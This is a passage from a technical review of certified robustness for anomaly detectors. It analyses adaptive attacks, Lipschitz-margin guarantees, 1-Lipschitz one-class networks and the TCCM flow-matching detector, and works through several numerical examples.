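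Even 67.1% may be too high. On VisA the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than the standard one, which an attacker who knows the defence could also use. The adaptive search had therefore not found the worst changes there, and a stronger one might lower the other results too. Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the test rules out hidden gradients as the explanation for the defence's success, but one imperfect adaptive attack cannot establish that.

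The attack's goal is another reason for caution. In an image of a defective item, the attack lowers the scores of damaged patches and raises those of normal ones. This confuses a detector that has to locate the damage, but raising any patch's score can also raise the score of the whole image. An attacker who only wanted to get a defective item past inspection would try to lower every patch's score.

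### A guarantee from a limited slope

However many attacks a detector withstands, a stronger one may still succeed. A guarantee has to cover every change up to some size, including those that no known attack would find. The simplest way to get one is to limit how steeply the score can change. Suppose that for any two inputs x and x′

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

The smallest such L is the score's Lipschitz constant. If an anomaly x scores m above the threshold τ, then after any change δ

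s(x + δ) ≥ τ + m − L·‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays above τ when ‖δ‖ < m/L, so no change smaller than m/L can hide the anomaly. By the same argument, no change that small can cause a false alarm on a normal input that scores m below the threshold.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the anomaly's score is 0.9 and L = 2. The margin is 0.4, so the attacker must change the image by at least 0.2. If the guarantee uses straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) and the image has 28 by 28 pixels, changing every pixel by one level out of 255 gives a distance of √784/255, or 0.11, which is within the guarantee. Changing every pixel by two levels gives 0.22, which exceeds it, and the usual attack limit of eight levels gives 0.88.

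*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) restates a similar rule for classifiers, in which the safe distance is the margin divided by cL, where c is √2 for the ℓ2 norm and 2 for ℓ∞. The factor c is needed because the attacker can lower one class's output while raising another's. It is not needed for a detector that compares a single score with a fixed threshold.

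Halving every score and the threshold halves both m and L, so the guarantee doesn't change. To give a strong guarantee, a detector must separate normal data from anomalies without a steep slope in its score. Whatever the training method, the safe distance cannot exceed the distance from the anomaly to the nearest input the detector accepts, because an attacker could move the anomaly there.

### One-class networks with a slope of at most one

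*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) builds a network whose Lipschitz constant L cannot exceed 1 in the ℓ2 norm. Its weight matrices preserve distances, and its activation function only sorts values within small groups, so no layer can move two inputs further apart. The output f(x) should approximate the signed distance to the edge of the normal data, positive inside and negative outside. A high value therefore indicates a normal input, the reverse of an anomaly score.

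Training needs artificial anomalies here too. The method starts with random points and moves them along the network's gradient towards the current boundary. It then trains the network to separate them from real data with the loss

λ·max(0, b − y·f(x)) − y·f(x)

where y is +1 for real data and −1 for artificial points. The second term pushes the two groups' outputs apart as far as the slope limit allows, and the first penalises points that are on the wrong side of the boundary or within b of it. After each round, the method moves new points towards the updated boundary.

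The paper proves that the network's output matches the true signed distance, apart from a small constant, if training finds the ideal solution and the artificial points properly fill the space around the data. The limit on the slope needs neither assumption, because it follows from how the network is built. The guarantees would therefore hold even for a badly trained network, but they would also apply to its wrong decisions.

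Béthune and colleagues turn the limit into a certified AUROC. An attack of length ε can raise or lower each score by at most ε, so a correctly ordered pair stays in order if its scores are more than 2ε apart. (The printed formula shifts the scores the wrong way, which would make AUROC rise with the size of the attack, but the reported results fall as they should.)

In the earlier example of ten normal records and five anomalies, the AUROC was 94%. If an attacker can move every score by 1, only the 40 pairs with scores more than 2 apart are certain to stay in the right order, so the certified AUROC is 80%. If the attacker can move scores by 2, the certified AUROC is 58%.

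Béthune and colleagues trained the network on one class at a time from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and treated the other classes as anomalies. The table shows each certified ℓ2 radius as the number of levels by which an attacker could change every value at once.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | MNIST, levels per pixel | MNIST AUROC | CIFAR-10, levels per value | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.5% | 0 | 57.4% |
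| 8/255 | 0.29 | 93.2% | 0.14 | 53.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.57 | 89.9% | 0.29 | 48.8% |
| 36/255 | 1.29 | 78.4% | 0.65 | 38.4% |
| 72/255 | 2.57 | 57.5% | 1.30 | 22.5% |

An ℓ2 radius of 8/255 allows much less change than the per-pixel limit of 8/255 in the PatchGuard and few-shot tests. The radius lets an attacker change one value by eight levels, or 64 values by one level each, while the per-pixel limit allows eight levels on every value at once. The largest certified radius in the table is 0.28. An attack that uses the full per-pixel limit everywhere has an ℓ2 length more than three times that on MNIST and about six times that on CIFAR-10. On a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, its ℓ2 length is 24.3.

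The MNIST results also vary widely around the average, depending on which digit is the normal class. At a radius of 72/255, the certified AUROC is 96.2% when the normal class is the digit 0 or 1, but only 14.1% when it is 2. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may do less damage. In tests with ℓ2 attacks, the network was also much more robust than Deep SVDD, particularly on CIFAR-10.

For photographs, the main problem is accuracy. Without an attack, Béthune and colleagues' network reached 57.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD. When they trained it on pictures of cats and used dogs as anomalies, AUROC barely exceeded 55%. They attribute this to the use of straight-line distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. Two photographs of cats can be further apart than photographs of a cat and a dog in the same pose.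 A network that has to follow this distance closely cannot separate dogs from cats by a wide margin, so its guarantees can protect only the low accuracy it has without an attack.

### A flow-matching detector that claims provable robustness

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, offer a guarantee for tables of numbers. Flow matching trains a network to give the direction in which data points should move, usually to turn random noise into realistic data. Their detector, TCCM, uses a simpler target. For a normal record x and a time t, the network f should output −x, the step that would take the record to the origin. The anomaly score is how far it misses:

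s(x) = ‖f(x, t) + x‖₂

On 47 standard data sets, TCCM had the best average AUROC rank of 45 detectors.

The robustness result is that if f has a slope of at most L in the ℓ2 norm, the score has a slope of at most L + 1. When the input changes by δ, f changes by at most L·‖δ‖ and x by ‖δ‖, so their sum changes by at most (L + 1)·‖δ‖. An anomaly with margin m is therefore still detected after any change shorter than m/(L + 1).

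This is correct, but it assumes a value for L, and the training objective does nothing to keep L small. Any network of this type has some finite L, so the proposition applies to fragile detectors as well as robust ones. It would also apply to an ordinary autoencoder, whose score is also the distance between an input and a network's output. Li and colleagues mention ways to control L, such as penalising steep gradients, but the guarantee is only useful in practice once L has been measured or limited.

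Without such control, L can become very large. Béthune and colleagues trained conventional networks on simple two-dimensional data and found slopes that ranged, depending on the data set, from at least 27 to at least 1,421. With a slope of 1,421, a margin of 0.4 would protect only against changes smaller than 0.0003. Those networks were trained as classifiers, which may encourage steeper slopes than TCCM's objective does, so these figures are only illustrative.

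The bound can also be too loose. Suppose f(x) = −Px, where P is the projection in a PCA detector. The score is then the distance from x to the normal subspace and has a slope of 1. Since f also has a slope of 1, the proposition bounds the score's slope by 2 and certifies only half the true safe distance.

The guarantee covers changes up to a certain ℓ2 length, but the attacks that Li and colleagues tested cap the change to each feature separately. The caps range from 0.1 to 3.0, with features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If a record has 100 features, changing each by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 length of 1, so the guarantee covers the attack only if the margin is greater than L + 1. At 3.0 per feature, the margin would have to be greater than 30(L + 1). Surviving these attacks would be useful evidence of robustness, but the certified radius could still be much smaller than the changes the detector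 survived.

A defender can calculate an upper limit on L from a trained network's weights. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) does this for its decoder by multiplying the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most that its weights can stretch any input. Two layers with norms of 3 and 4 give a limit of 12, but the true value of L may be much lower because the two layers may not stretch the same input direction the most. To certify a whole detector, a defender would have to include every stage between the input and the score in the calculation.
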